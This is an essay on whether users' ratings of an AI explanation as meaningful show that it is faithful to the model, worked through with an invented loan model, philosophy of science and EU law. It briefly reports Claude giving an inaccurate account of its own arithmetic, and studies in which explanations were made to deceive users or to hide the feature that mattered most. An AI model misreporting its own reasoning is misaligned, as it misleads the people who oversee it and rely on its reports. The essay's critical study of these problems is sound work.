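# Do users' judgements that an explanation is meaningful show that it truly describes the model?

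## Meaningful explanations and faithful explanations

An explanation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is any account of why the model gave a particular output, or of how it works in general. People want such accounts because most modern models are produced by training on large amounts of data, and even their developers cannot directly see how they reach an output. Some of these models assess loan applications or estimate whether a defendant is likely to be arrested again. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) trace part of the demand to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which both call for information about the reasoning behind decisions, including automated ones.

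Developers often test an explanation with a user evaluation, in which they show it to people and ask whether it makes sense, satisfies them or helps them. The answers are good evidence about the people, but how much they reveal about the model depends on whether the explanations people find meaningful also tend to be true of the model.

### Kinds of explanation

Input importance scores estimate how much each part of the input mattered to the model's prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) writes them as a list a₁, …, aₙ, where aᵢ is the score for piece i of a text divided into n pieces. In Sun's fact-checking example, the top-scoring words might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". The simplest way to get the scores is to delete a word and measure how much the output changes. A popular method called LIME runs the model on many slight variations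 of the input, fits a simple model to the outputs and uses that simple model's weights as the scores. Another method, SHAP, treats the input features as players in a cooperative game whose payoff is the model's output, and scores each feature by its average contribution across combinations of the others.

A rule states conditions under which the model gives a certain output. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) gives the example of a lender's rule that every customer with an income of at most 500 and an employment history of at most 10 years was refused. Some methods take their rules from a stand-in for the model. LORE, for example, described in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), generates artificial cases close to the one in question, builds a small decision tree from them and reads the rule off a path through the tree.

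A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 a year but would have got one on £45,000. As Phillips and colleagues point out, such an explanation need not reveal anything about how the system works internally, so a company can provide it without disclosing trade secrets.

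Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also give reasons in ordinary prose, either step by step before the answer (a "chain of thought") or afterwards on request. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers asked the model Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

While a language model processes text, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Researchers look for patterns in those numbers, called features, that become active on recognisable subjects, and they label these features to describe parts of the model's machinery. According to Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a feature usually gets its label when a person or another model examines the inputs on which it is most active and notes what they have in common. One feature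 in a version of Claude is labelled "Texas" and becomes active when the question is about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Machines now do much of this labelling. In OpenAI's 2023 work *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a description for each of the 307,200 neurons (the basic internal units) of the older model GPT-2. A newer technique turns a whole internal state into a few fragments of English instead of a one-phrase label. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the model is writing a couplet, and the generated text mentions a planned rhyme, "rabbit", before the model has written the line.

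### Two separate principles

Phillips and colleagues wrote their report for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, to identify what one would have to measure in an explanation. They set out four principles. The principle they call Explanation requires only that the system give some evidence or reasons, of any quality. Knowledge Limits requires the system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. The other two bear directly on user evaluations.

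A system fulfils the Meaningful principle if the intended recipients understand its explanations. The standard therefore depends on the audience. A developer looking for a bug and a customer with a refusal letter want different things, and the same person may want something different after a year's experience with the system. In a user evaluation, the recipients usually judge the explanations themselves, so an explanation counts as meaningful if they find it understandable and sensible.

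Explanation Accuracy requires that an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output" or accurately describes the system's process. Phillips and colleagues explicitly say that the Explanation and Meaningful principles do not require this. A system could fully meet both principles, with every customer understanding its explanations, even if all of them were false. Their report therefore reviews ways to evaluate meaningfulness and accuracy under separate headings.

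The two principles are in tension. A full technical account may be accurate but too difficult for most readers, while a short one that everybody understands may leave out nearly everything. Phillips and colleagues mention the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which omits the forecasters' reasons for issuing it but is still the right thing to send to a town in a tornado's path. They therefore let the standard of accuracy vary with the level of detail the audience needs. This allows an explanation to leave things out, but not to cite a factor the system never used.

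Language model researchers make nearly the same distinction in different terms. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Faithfulness corresponds closely to NIST's Explanation Accuracy. Plausibility is less close to meaningfulness, since a reader can understand an explanation without believing it. The vocabulary was unsettled in 2020, when Jacovi and Goldberg listed "fidelity", "descriptive accuracy" and half a dozen other near-synonyms for faithfulness, but their pair of terms has since become standard. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, define a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct.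 Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, apply both terms to the reasons that language models write for their own outputs. Sun adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps a person reach a goal, and treats all three as different dimensions of quality.

It is easy to build a system that gives plausible explanations with no grounds for calling them faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one in which a model makes decisions and a second component, trained on explanations written by people, explains them. The second component learns to produce what people would say about such a decision, but nothing in the training ties its explanations to what the first model did.

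The natural language autoencoder, the technique behind the "rabbit" example, has a check that looks stronger. One copy of the model turns an internal state into text, another copy tries to rebuild the state from the text alone, and training rewards text that allows a close reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld object that this rewards text for identifying the state, which doesn't require describing it correctly. Similarly, people in an office can know who is meant by the nickname "Lofty" even if that person is short. Anthropic accepts that the generated text can be wrong, and its researchers look for corroboration from independent methods before relying on it fully.

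People can also contribute to the gap by misinterpreting an explanation. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, divide an explanation into evidence drawn from the model and someone's interpretation of that evidence. For example, a score of 0.7 beside a word is evidence, while "the model decided mainly on this word" is an interpretation that may be wrong even when the score is computed correctly. Rizzo and colleagues note that people tend to explain behaviour in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, and that explaining a model this way can produce interpretations that are plausible but not faithful.

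Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. Suppose the explanation cites the defendant's earlier convictions, but the score rests on something else. The judge might discount a clumsy explanation, but this one is convincing, so the judge uses it in the ruling and nobody thinks to contest the factor that determined the score. Jacovi and Goldberg say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. Phillips and colleagues warn that an inaccurate explanation in the same setting could lead to a miscarriage of justice.

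Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will not match what the model does on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. They also hold that people's judgement of an explanation's quality measures only its plausibility.

### Right decisions with false explanations

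Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement was correct. A system can have either without the other, so an explanation can faithfully describe how the system reached a bad decision.

Claude gave the correct answer to the sum, 95, but a false explanation of how it got there. Anthropic's researchers traced the computation inside the model and found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the total and the other determining its last digit. Claude's written explanation instead described carrying the 1. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic in a single pass. Their tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so their account of the two paths is also an approximation,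 but unlike Claude's explanation, it is based on the model's internals.

Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that an explanation can also be faithful when the model is wrong, if it reflects the reasoning behind the mistake. Rizzo and colleagues recall an image classifier that had learned to recognise huskies by the snow around them. If such a model were shown a different breed in a snowy field, it could well answer "husky", and "because of the snow" would be a true explanation of that wrong answer. It would also help the developer see what to fix. An evaluator who marks an explanation down because the decision was wrong, or up because it was right, is judging the decision rather than the explanation.

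Humans are no better at explaining their own decisions faithfully. Phillips and colleagues review studies of choice blindness, in which participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. People also do many tasks with high accuracy but cannot say how they do them.

### An invented loan model

An invented example makes the gap between meaningful and faithful explanations easy to measure, because its author can stipulate how the model works. Suppose a lender's model refuses applicants if and only if their postcode is on a flagged list, regardless of income. The lender has records of 1,000 past applicants and two candidate explanations of the refusals. Explanation A is "refused for low income" and explanation B is "refused for postcode". Each can be used to predict the model's decisions.

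| Income | Postcode | Applicants | Model's output | Prediction from A | Prediction from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Flagged | 380 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| High | Flagged | 20 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse |
| Low | Unflagged | 20 | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| High | Unflagged | 580 | Approve | Approve | Approve |

A gives the same output as the model for 380 + 580 = 960 of the 1,000 applicants, and B does so for all of them. This share, called output agreement, is 96 per cent for A and 100 per cent for B. A's score is high because 380 of the 400 applicants with low incomes live in flagged postcodes. But A is false of the model, even for the 380 refused applicants whose outcome it predicts correctly. One of them could believe A, find a better-paid job, apply again from the same address and be refused again.

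Output agreement is thus a weaker property than faithfulness, because a model can reach the same output in different ways. In an example from Rizzo and colleagues, a classifier that tells zebras from salmon might use stripes and gills, or it might use savannah and river. B is faithful because the stipulated model decides by postcode, which is also why B scores perfectly on the records. B's faithfulness doesn't justify the lender's decisions, since refusing people by postcode may be poor lending and may be unlawful.

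The lender then runs a user evaluation in which people rate how much sense each explanation makes on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanation A averages 6.1 and B averages 3.8, probably because people expect a lender to look at income and find a postcode a strange reason to turn somebody down.

In a real case, the developer wouldn't be told the model's rule and would have only the two explanations, their average ratings of 6.1 and 3.8, and perhaps the records. What can anyone conclude about the model from those ratings?

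## Deciding what the explanation is supposed to be true of

The answer depends on what the lender wants to claim. "Explanation A is good" could mean that it helps the people who read it, that it matches the model's decisions, or that it describes how the model reaches them. These are progressively stronger claims about the model, and each needs its own evidence.

### Helpfulness, output agreement and faithfulness

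The weakest claim is that an explanation helps certain users with a certain task. An evaluator can test this by comparing how well people do the task with the explanation to how well others do it without. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives a way to calculate how much an explanation could add to what people can do without it, and applies it to two earlier experiments. In one, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, participants judged the sentiment of a text, and the explanations contained little that they couldn't work out for themselves. The calculation would have predicted before the second experiment that the explanations would not help.

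An explanation can be helpful without being true. If the lender wants fewer complaints, Explanation A may well achieve that, since applicants who hear that their income is too low will probably leave without complaining. A true explanation can also fail to help. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of software that identifies fake reviews, warns that users may find explanations of a model's internals opaque or arbitrary.

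Output agreement is a claim about the model's behaviour, so it can be tested without asking users. The claim means little unless it states which inputs it covers. Explanation A agrees with the model on 96 per cent of the lender's past applicants. If applicants were spread equally across the four combinations of income and postcode, the figure would be 50 per cent. Among the 40 applicants whose income and postcode point to different decisions, it is zero.

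Faithfulness is the strongest claim because it concerns the process behind the outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it for neural networks, in which each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. An explanation in the form of an algorithm implies what those activations should be. The explanation is faithful over a set of inputs *D* to the extent that, for those inputs, the activations it implies at each layer *i*, *sᵢ*, closely match the ones the model produces, *xᵢ*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast this with output agreement, a match between final outputs alone.

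Their definition doesn't settle how detailed the explanation should be. A complete record of the network's arithmetic on one input would be perfectly faithful, and would prove that this input gives this output, but it wouldn't help anyone understand the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the right level of detail depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who has to guarantee that a system is safe needs a more precise account than someone who only wants to steer it roughly. A claim of faithfulness should therefore state its level of detail as well as its range of inputs. Explanation B, "refused for postcode", is faithful at the level of which inputs the model uses, but it leaves out how the model stores its list and looks things up.

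### Truth and the feeling of understanding

Many philosophers of science would accept only the strongest claim. Carl Hempel, whose mid-twentieth-century work shaped the modern debate, held that a scientific explanation must be true. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives the usual argument that without this requirement, Ptolemy's astronomy and the phlogiston theory of burning would count as genuine explanations.

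Páez reports that Hempel and Wesley Salmon, another leading theorist of explanation, regarded understanding as a psychological by-product of explanation, which a philosophical theory of explanation could leave aside. This view bears directly on user evaluations, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (Kim, 2018) gives an example that shows its appeal. A small boy asks a biomedical researcher why his brother has Down's syndrome, and the researcher hands him the latest scientific paper on chromosome 21. The boy can't follow the paper, but that doesn't make it wrong, and feeling that he understood it wouldn't make it right. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy no doubt felt that they understood the planets, even though his theory wrongly had them orbiting the Earth.

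If Hempel and Salmon are right, the average rating of 6.1 for explanation A is a psychological fact about its readers. Some later philosophers give understanding a much larger role, but few equate it with the feeling of having understood. They usually require an ability, such as saying what would have happened if things had been different. Even on their view, a rating of how much sense an explanation makes would be weak evidence of understanding.

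### The no-miracles argument

Realists about explanations of AI models hold that a model has a real internal process and that a good explanation describes it. They need some reason to think researchers can tell when they have succeeded. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt one from a well-known defence of science that the philosopher Hilary Putnam put forward in the 1970s. Scientific theories make remarkably accurate predictions about things nobody had observed when the theories were devised. Putnam argued that this success would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. It is more reasonable to suppose that our best theories are approximately true and that the unseen things they mention, such as electrons, exist.

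Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the argument twice. They first put a neural network in place of the scientific theory. Networks often make accurate predictions about data they were not trained on, which would be miraculous if nothing inside them corresponded to the things and regularities in the world that the data came from. They conclude that a successful network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation.

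They then substitute a researcher's explanation for the theory and the network for the world, and set two conditions. The explanation must predict the relevant information in each layer's activations very well, and the activations must really represent something. For the second condition they borrow criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent a property of the input, such as "contains a question", if they carry information about it, removing that information makes the model do worse at its task, and inserting the right activations can make the model treat an input without the property as if it had it. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if an explanation met both conditions and was still badly wrong, so there is reason to believe that an explanation that meets them roughly matches the ur-explanation.

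The loan example shows why the conditions are essential. Explanation A is 96 per cent accurate even though the model ignores income, because income and postcode are correlated in the records. Such correlations are common in real data, and they let a false explanation predict outputs very well. Someone who looked only at outputs could wrongly argue that A's accuracy would be a miracle if the model ignored income. Explanation A would fail Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions, because removing all information about income from the model would not change any decision.

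An explanation is less likely to succeed by luck when it is tested inside the model, but how strongly success supports it depends on how many of the candidate explanations were false. Suppose researchers consider 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are faithful, and use a test that every faithful explanation passes and 95 per cent of unfaithful ones fail. The 10 faithful explanations pass, but so do about 50 of the other 990, so only about one in six of those that pass is faithful. In Bayesian terms, passing the test multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 1/0.05 = 20, which gives odds of roughly 1 to 5. Ignoring the prior odds is the base rate fallacy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that an earlier mathematical version of the no-miracles argument commits this fallacy, and they refer readers to a later version that avoids it.

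They also caution that the statistical tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak to show that an explanation is faithful. They name one explanation that might meet their standard, an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic (the kind used to add hours on a clock). Some other explanations match the model less well layer by layer, and replacing part of the model's computation with them noticeably changes its performance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) that two teams have produced apparently valid explanations of the same model that contradict each other.

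Ayonrinde and Jaburi's first use of the argument is the more doubtful one, but a realist doesn't need it. They acknowledge that a network may predict well because it has memorised answers or relies on a patchwork of unreliable shortcuts. The lender's model contains only a list of postcodes, nothing like a law of who repays loans. It still decides in a particular way, so an explanation of how it decides can be true or false, whether or not the model itself represents the world accurately.

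The no-miracles argument thus gives some support to explanations that researchers have tested against a reasonable set of rivals by intervening inside the model. It doesn't support explanations that people merely rate highly, because a false explanation could easily score 6.1 out of 7 if it matched what readers expect of a lender.

### Accepting an explanation without believing it

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen rejected the inference from a theory's success to its truth. According to his constructive empiricism, science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning they fit the observable facts. A scientist who accepts a theory believes it is adequate and commits to working with it, but needn't believe its claims about things nobody can observe. When two theories are both adequate, it is rational to choose the more useful one.

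In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues apply this view to AI models whose workings are hidden. A theory of such a model must agree with every output observed so far and predict new outputs well enough to meet a standard that the user sets. There must also be an algorithm for revising the theory when a new output contradicts it. Users' needs, such as a preference for short rules, then guide the choice among theories that meet these requirements. Van Fraassen calls such considerations "pragmatic virtues".

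Müller and colleagues wrote a program, CoBoT, that builds theories of this kind. A theory is a set of rules called "boxes". Each box gives a range of values for each of a few input features and assigns a class to any input that falls within those ranges. For each input, CoBoT uses another method, such as LIME, to find the features that mattered most, and builds the box from those alone. If a later input falls in a box whose class differs from the model's output, CoBoT breaks up that box and tries to merge the pieces into new ones. In one trial, the model sorted abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes. After 1,671 observations and 328 revisions, CoBoT had a theory of 72 boxes that correctly predicted the model's output for 87 per cent of new cases. The model classified only 64 per cent of the abalone correctly, but this doesn't count against the theory, because the theory is meant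 to describe the model.

A constructive empiricist who had the lender's full records would reject explanation A, however highly readers rated it, because 40 of the 1,000 decisions contradict it. The ratings could matter only if the lender had just the 960 records in which income and postcode predict the same decision. Both explanations would then fit every record, and the lender could reasonably choose to work with A because readers prefer it. But accepting A in this sense doesn't require believing that the model decides by income. If the lender stated that as fact in a refusal letter, it would be claiming more than it had accepted.

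The most debatable part of this approach is its treatment of faithfulness. Müller and colleagues designed CoBoT to follow the model's reasoning as well as its outputs, as far as that reasoning can be observed. Yet they class this as a pragmatic virtue too, because they hold that the true reasoning of a black box is by definition unobservable. The choice of method for finding the important features then also becomes a matter of convenience. On one of their datasets, LIME failed to give a usable explanation in 56 per cent of cases, so they used Integrated Gradients instead. A realist would want to know which method identified the features the model really used.

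Their reasoning suits an applicant or an outside auditor, who can submit inputs and read outputs but can't look inside the model. It suits the model's developer less well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers with full access to a network can measure everything in it exactly and intervene at any point. The activations are observable to these researchers, so a theory that gets the activations wrong isn't empirically adequate. The two camps would still disagree about what makes one adequate theory better than another, though neither treats readers' approval as evidence about the model. *Evaluating Explanations* treats simplicity and several other qualities as signs that an explanation is true, and separates them from qualities that researchers merely value. Van Fraassen treats simplicity and those other qualities as reasons to use an explanation, not as signs that it is true.

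### Understanding through simplification

Páez gives up the requirement of truth for a different reason. A traditional causal explanation has to be true, and Páez argues that nobody can give one for the decisions of a black-box model, whose internal state may consist of millions of interdependent values. In Páez's view, researchers should aim for understanding, which is compatible with some falsehood. A map of an underground railway distorts the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels, which makes the network easier for passengers to understand. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though the physics is strictly false.

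The claim that true causal explanations are impossible now looks too strong, since Anthropic's researchers have traced, at least in part, how Claude adds 36 and 59. But there is still a case for simplifying explanations, because a complete causal account would usually be too long for anyone to use.

Páez is much stricter than the phrase "giving up truth" suggests. The railway map has to show the right number of lines, stations and intersections. A simplified model of an AI system has to be as faithful to the original as possible and "absolutely transparent" about its limitations. Páez also thinks it is not enough to know which inputs go with which outputs, because that knowledge may not hold for new kinds of data and doesn't help anyone decide who is responsible for a harmful decision. So although Páez counts as a pragmatist, he would not be satisfied with a simplified model that only matched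 the original's outputs.

Explanation A fails by this standard as well. Páez discusses the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's example of someone who believes that vandals burned down his house when the cause was faulty wiring. Pritchard says that this person doesn't understand why the house burned down. Páez replies that the verdict is less obvious in complicated cases like the bridge. The difference seems to be that Newtonian physics is only very slightly wrong about the forces that brought the bridge down, while the homeowner has the wrong cause altogether. A rejected applicant who believes explanation A also has the wrong cause.

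Other philosophers defend simplified explanations as idealizations, the deliberate distortions that scientists introduce into their theories. A standard example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas on the false assumption that its particles never interact. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, explains why physicists keep the law although they have more accurate equations. At low pressure and high temperature, each term added to account for the interactions makes a vanishingly small difference. Leaving the interactions out of the law shows that they don't matter under those conditions. At high pressure they do matter, so physicists use another law.

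On this view, LIME does something similar. The simple model it fits doesn't work like the original and sometimes makes different predictions. But by setting the influence of minor features to zero, it can show a reader which features made the difference to a particular decision. If this defence succeeds, we can't reject an explanation just because it is partly false; we also have to know what it is false about.

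### Useful deceptions

Any view that judges explanations by what they do for people faces the objection that a deception can do a great deal for them. Kim asks why, if the purpose of an explanation is to make cancer doctors trust an AI's diagnoses, we shouldn't give them one that hypnotises them. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people's readiness to trust explanations leaves them open to deceptive ones that follow all the best practice in the field, and they demonstrate this in a user study. Deception can also be unintentional. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces some deceptive explanations to technical limitations, human biases and organisational priorities. A lender that sent out whichever explanation had the highest average rating would deceive its applicants without anyone intending to.

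In reply, Kim keeps the focus on users but judges an explanation by how well it lets them answer "what if things had been different?" questions. The explanation must also be reasonably accurate about the AI's internal workings, and users' correct answers must not be due to luck. An evaluator can check for luck by asking several versions of the same question.

Kim illustrates this with a Black applicant whose mortgage application an AI has turned down. The bank submits ten fictitious applications, all as strong as the real one, five from white applicants and five from Black applicants. The AI accepts all five white applicants and two of the Black ones. The bank then finds that the AI has linked African American names with postcodes where poverty is high, and poverty with the likelihood of repayment. A good explanation from the bank should let the applicant say that a whiter-sounding name would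 have made approval more likely.

The hypnotised doctors would fail this requirement, because they would trust the diagnoses but couldn't say what would change them. Explanation A would fail it too, as long as the evaluator compares people's answers with what the model does. Readers of A would say that a higher income would have led to approval, which is wrong for an applicant in a flagged postcode. But no answer from a user can show that an explanation meets the requirement of accuracy about internal workings. Kim has in effect added a claim of faithfulness to a claim about users, and somebody must check the faithfulness claim separately.

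Sullivan tries to distinguish idealization from deception using a theory from the philosopher Michael Strevens, on which a good idealization distorts only things that make no difference to the result. Sullivan's example of a bad distortion is a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To keep the calculations manageable, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later dropped the assumption. On this theory, the model went wrong because it distorted something that made a difference to the question people were using it to answer. Falsehood alone can't have been the problem, because the ideal gas law also contains a falsehood.

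Sullivan turns this into rules for assessing an AI explanation. The "map" rule requires the explanation to give the same output as the model for every input. The "elimination" rule requires the model's decision to stay the same when the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant are removed from the input. A third rule relaxes either of these so that it only has to hold with more than a certain probability.

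Of the two explanations of the lender's refusals, only explanation B passes both map and elimination, since the model still refuses an applicant from a flagged postcode when it has no information about income. Explanation A fails map, though it would pass a relaxed version that required 95 per cent agreement. It fails elimination completely, because it treats postcode as irrelevant, and without a flagged postcode the model refuses nobody. An explanation can therefore agree with most of the model's outputs and still misrepresent the one feature that made the difference. Sullivan points out that passing map does not depend on which features an explanation identifies as relevant, and suggests that a good idealization may have to satisfy both rules.

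Existing methods don't do well by this standard. Sullivan cites an experiment in which the best feature-importance method agreed with the model only about 85 per cent of the time, and another in which researchers got LIME and SHAP to hide the feature that mattered most. In 2024 Sullivan knew of no experimental test that captured elimination. So defending simplified explanations as idealizations shows that they could give real understanding, but not that any given explanation does.

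It also matters who reads the explanation. The ideal gas law works partly because physicists know where it stops being accurate. An applicant with a refusal letter lacks that kind of knowledge and may take a rough approximation for the whole truth. Sullivan therefore wants evaluators to check whether users understand an explanation's purpose and limits. A user evaluation is a good way to check this, because the question is about what users understand.

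Sullivan's scheme starts with an explanation's purpose, because the purpose determines which facts about the model the explanation must not distort. A counterfactual explanation, for example, may help someone understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one. An applicant who only wants a loan needs to know of a feasible change that would get it approved, while one who wants to challenge the lender in court needs to know the real basis for the refusal, even if they cannot change it.

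### What the law means by "meaningful"

European Union law limits a lender's choice among these claims. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them, and the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that the customer was not creditworthy.

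The Court held that the customer can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that it might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in their personal data would have led to a different result. A company that objects that the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

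"Meaningful" in this ruling therefore covers both principles that NIST separates, since the information has to be understandable and correct. The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, though not a very detailed one. The remark about different personal data is less demanding, because someone can find out what a change would have done by running the model on altered inputs, without looking inside it. Explanation A fails both requirements, because the lender did not apply a rule about income and a higher income would not have changed the result. Ratings from applicants could help to show that a refusal letter is intelligible, but not that it is correct.

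Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone. That person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's part in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The wording covers the whole procedure, including anything staff did with the model's output, and doesn't expressly require an account of the model's internal process. But a lender could hardly describe the main elements of a refusal correctly without mentioning the postcode that caused it. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR ruling still matters for credit decisions. In November 2025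 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and lenders can check the current consolidated text for the dates that apply.

Annex IV of the Act lists the technical documentation that the provider of a high-risk system must prepare, mainly for the authorities. It includes the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the system is designed to optimise. This describes how people built the system, which may differ from what a trained model ends up doing. The lender's documentation could truthfully record that the developers gave the model both income and postcode and trained it to predict repayment, and an inspector who read it would still not know that the model ignores income.

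## What users' ratings measure

The ratings of 6.1 for explanation A and 3.8 for explanation B came from a single question about how much sense each explanation made. In most rating studies, participants see some explanations and then rate how strongly they agree with several statements, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. The researchers average each person's answers to similar statements into one score, then compare the scores for different explanations.

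### Questions and comparison groups

Some of these statements are about the reader and others about the model. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) uses six statements based on an established questionnaire, including one that calls the explanation "satisfying" and another that calls it "accurate". Readers know better than anyone whether an explanation satisfies them, but accuracy is a fact about the model, which most readers have never seen at work. If the lender asked applicants whether explanation A reflects how its model decides, they could only go by their general idea of how lenders decide. Their answers would probably be much the same as when they rated how much sense A made.

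A score also needs a comparison. Researchers often compare people who saw an explanation with people who saw none. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) object that almost any explanation will look good beside no explanation. They recommend comparing explanations with placebic ones, which have the form of an explanation but give no new information. For example, the lender could also test a letter that says "refused because the application did not meet our lending criteria". If that letter averaged 5.9, the 6.1 for explanation A would look much less impressive.

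Some researchers estimate plausibility without recruiting participants. They measure how closely an explanation matches one that people have already given, for example by counting the words marked as important in both. This method is inexpensive and popular. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of 312 papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 that included a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, more than measured any other quality.

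### Can people judge faithfulness?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgements of an explanation's quality should not be used to evaluate its faithfulness. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct answers to check the judgements against.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reaches a similar conclusion through a causal analysis. How convincing people find an explanation depends on its content and on what they already believe. Once we know the content, we learn nothing more about the model's inner workings from people's reactions to it.

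Both arguments work for a reader who knows nothing about the model beyond the explanation. But a reader can already understand part of how a model behaves. Suppose one of the lender's employees remembers one of the 20 applicants in the records whom the model refused despite a high income. This employee may not know that the model uses postcodes, and could still learn something from explanation B, but already knows enough to reject explanation A as a full account of the refusals.

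Partial knowledge of this kind is more useful for exposing false explanations than for confirming true ones. One high-income refusal contradicts A, while a hundred low-income refusals are consistent with both A and B. Jacovi and Goldberg notice the same asymmetry in a test of whether an explanation method gives similar explanations for similar inputs and outputs. A single failure counts against the method, but proving it faithful would require checking a huge number of cases.

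To judge whether an explanation truly describes a model, users need knowledge of the model as well as its subject. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a doctor may spot flawed reasoning in a medical explanation that convinces a layperson. That helps in deciding whether to follow the advice. But if the model really did reason that way, the doctor would be giving a low rating to a faithful explanation. Technical expertise doesn't guarantee careful judgement either. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which data scientists and machine learning engineers took visual explanations at face value.

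So Jacovi and Goldberg's claim fits the participants in a typical rating study, but not everyone. When a participant knows something relevant, the evaluator should ask what it is. The employee remembers a refused applicant with a high income, which is a counterexample that anyone can look up, but the evaluator could only guess at it from a rating of 2 out of 7.

### How much a high rating can show

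A rating is evidence of faithfulness only if faithful explanations earn it more often than unfaithful ones. Let *p* be the probability that an explanation is faithful before anyone has rated it. Let *h* be the share of faithful explanations that get a high rating, and *u* the share of unfaithful explanations that get one. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a highly rated explanation is faithful is

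*ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*u*).

The table shows the result when the initial probability that an explanation is faithful, *p*, is 50 per cent.

| Faithful explanations rated highly (*h*) | Unfaithful explanations rated highly (*u*) | Probability of faithfulness after a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 80% | 75% | 52% |
| 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 60% | 75% | 44% |

In the first two rows, four in five faithful explanations earn a high rating. A high rating is strong evidence of faithfulness in the first row but almost no evidence in the second, because its strength as evidence depends just as much on how often unfaithful explanations earn one. A study that reports only that people liked a method's explanations gives *h* at best. In the last row, readers prefer unfaithful explanations, so a high rating is a reason to doubt that an explanation is faithful.

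Recruiting more participants doesn't solve this problem. If the lender asked 10,000 people instead of 100, it would know A's average rating more precisely. But most of those people would share the expectation that lenders look at income, so their agreement would still be evidence about that expectation rather than about the model.

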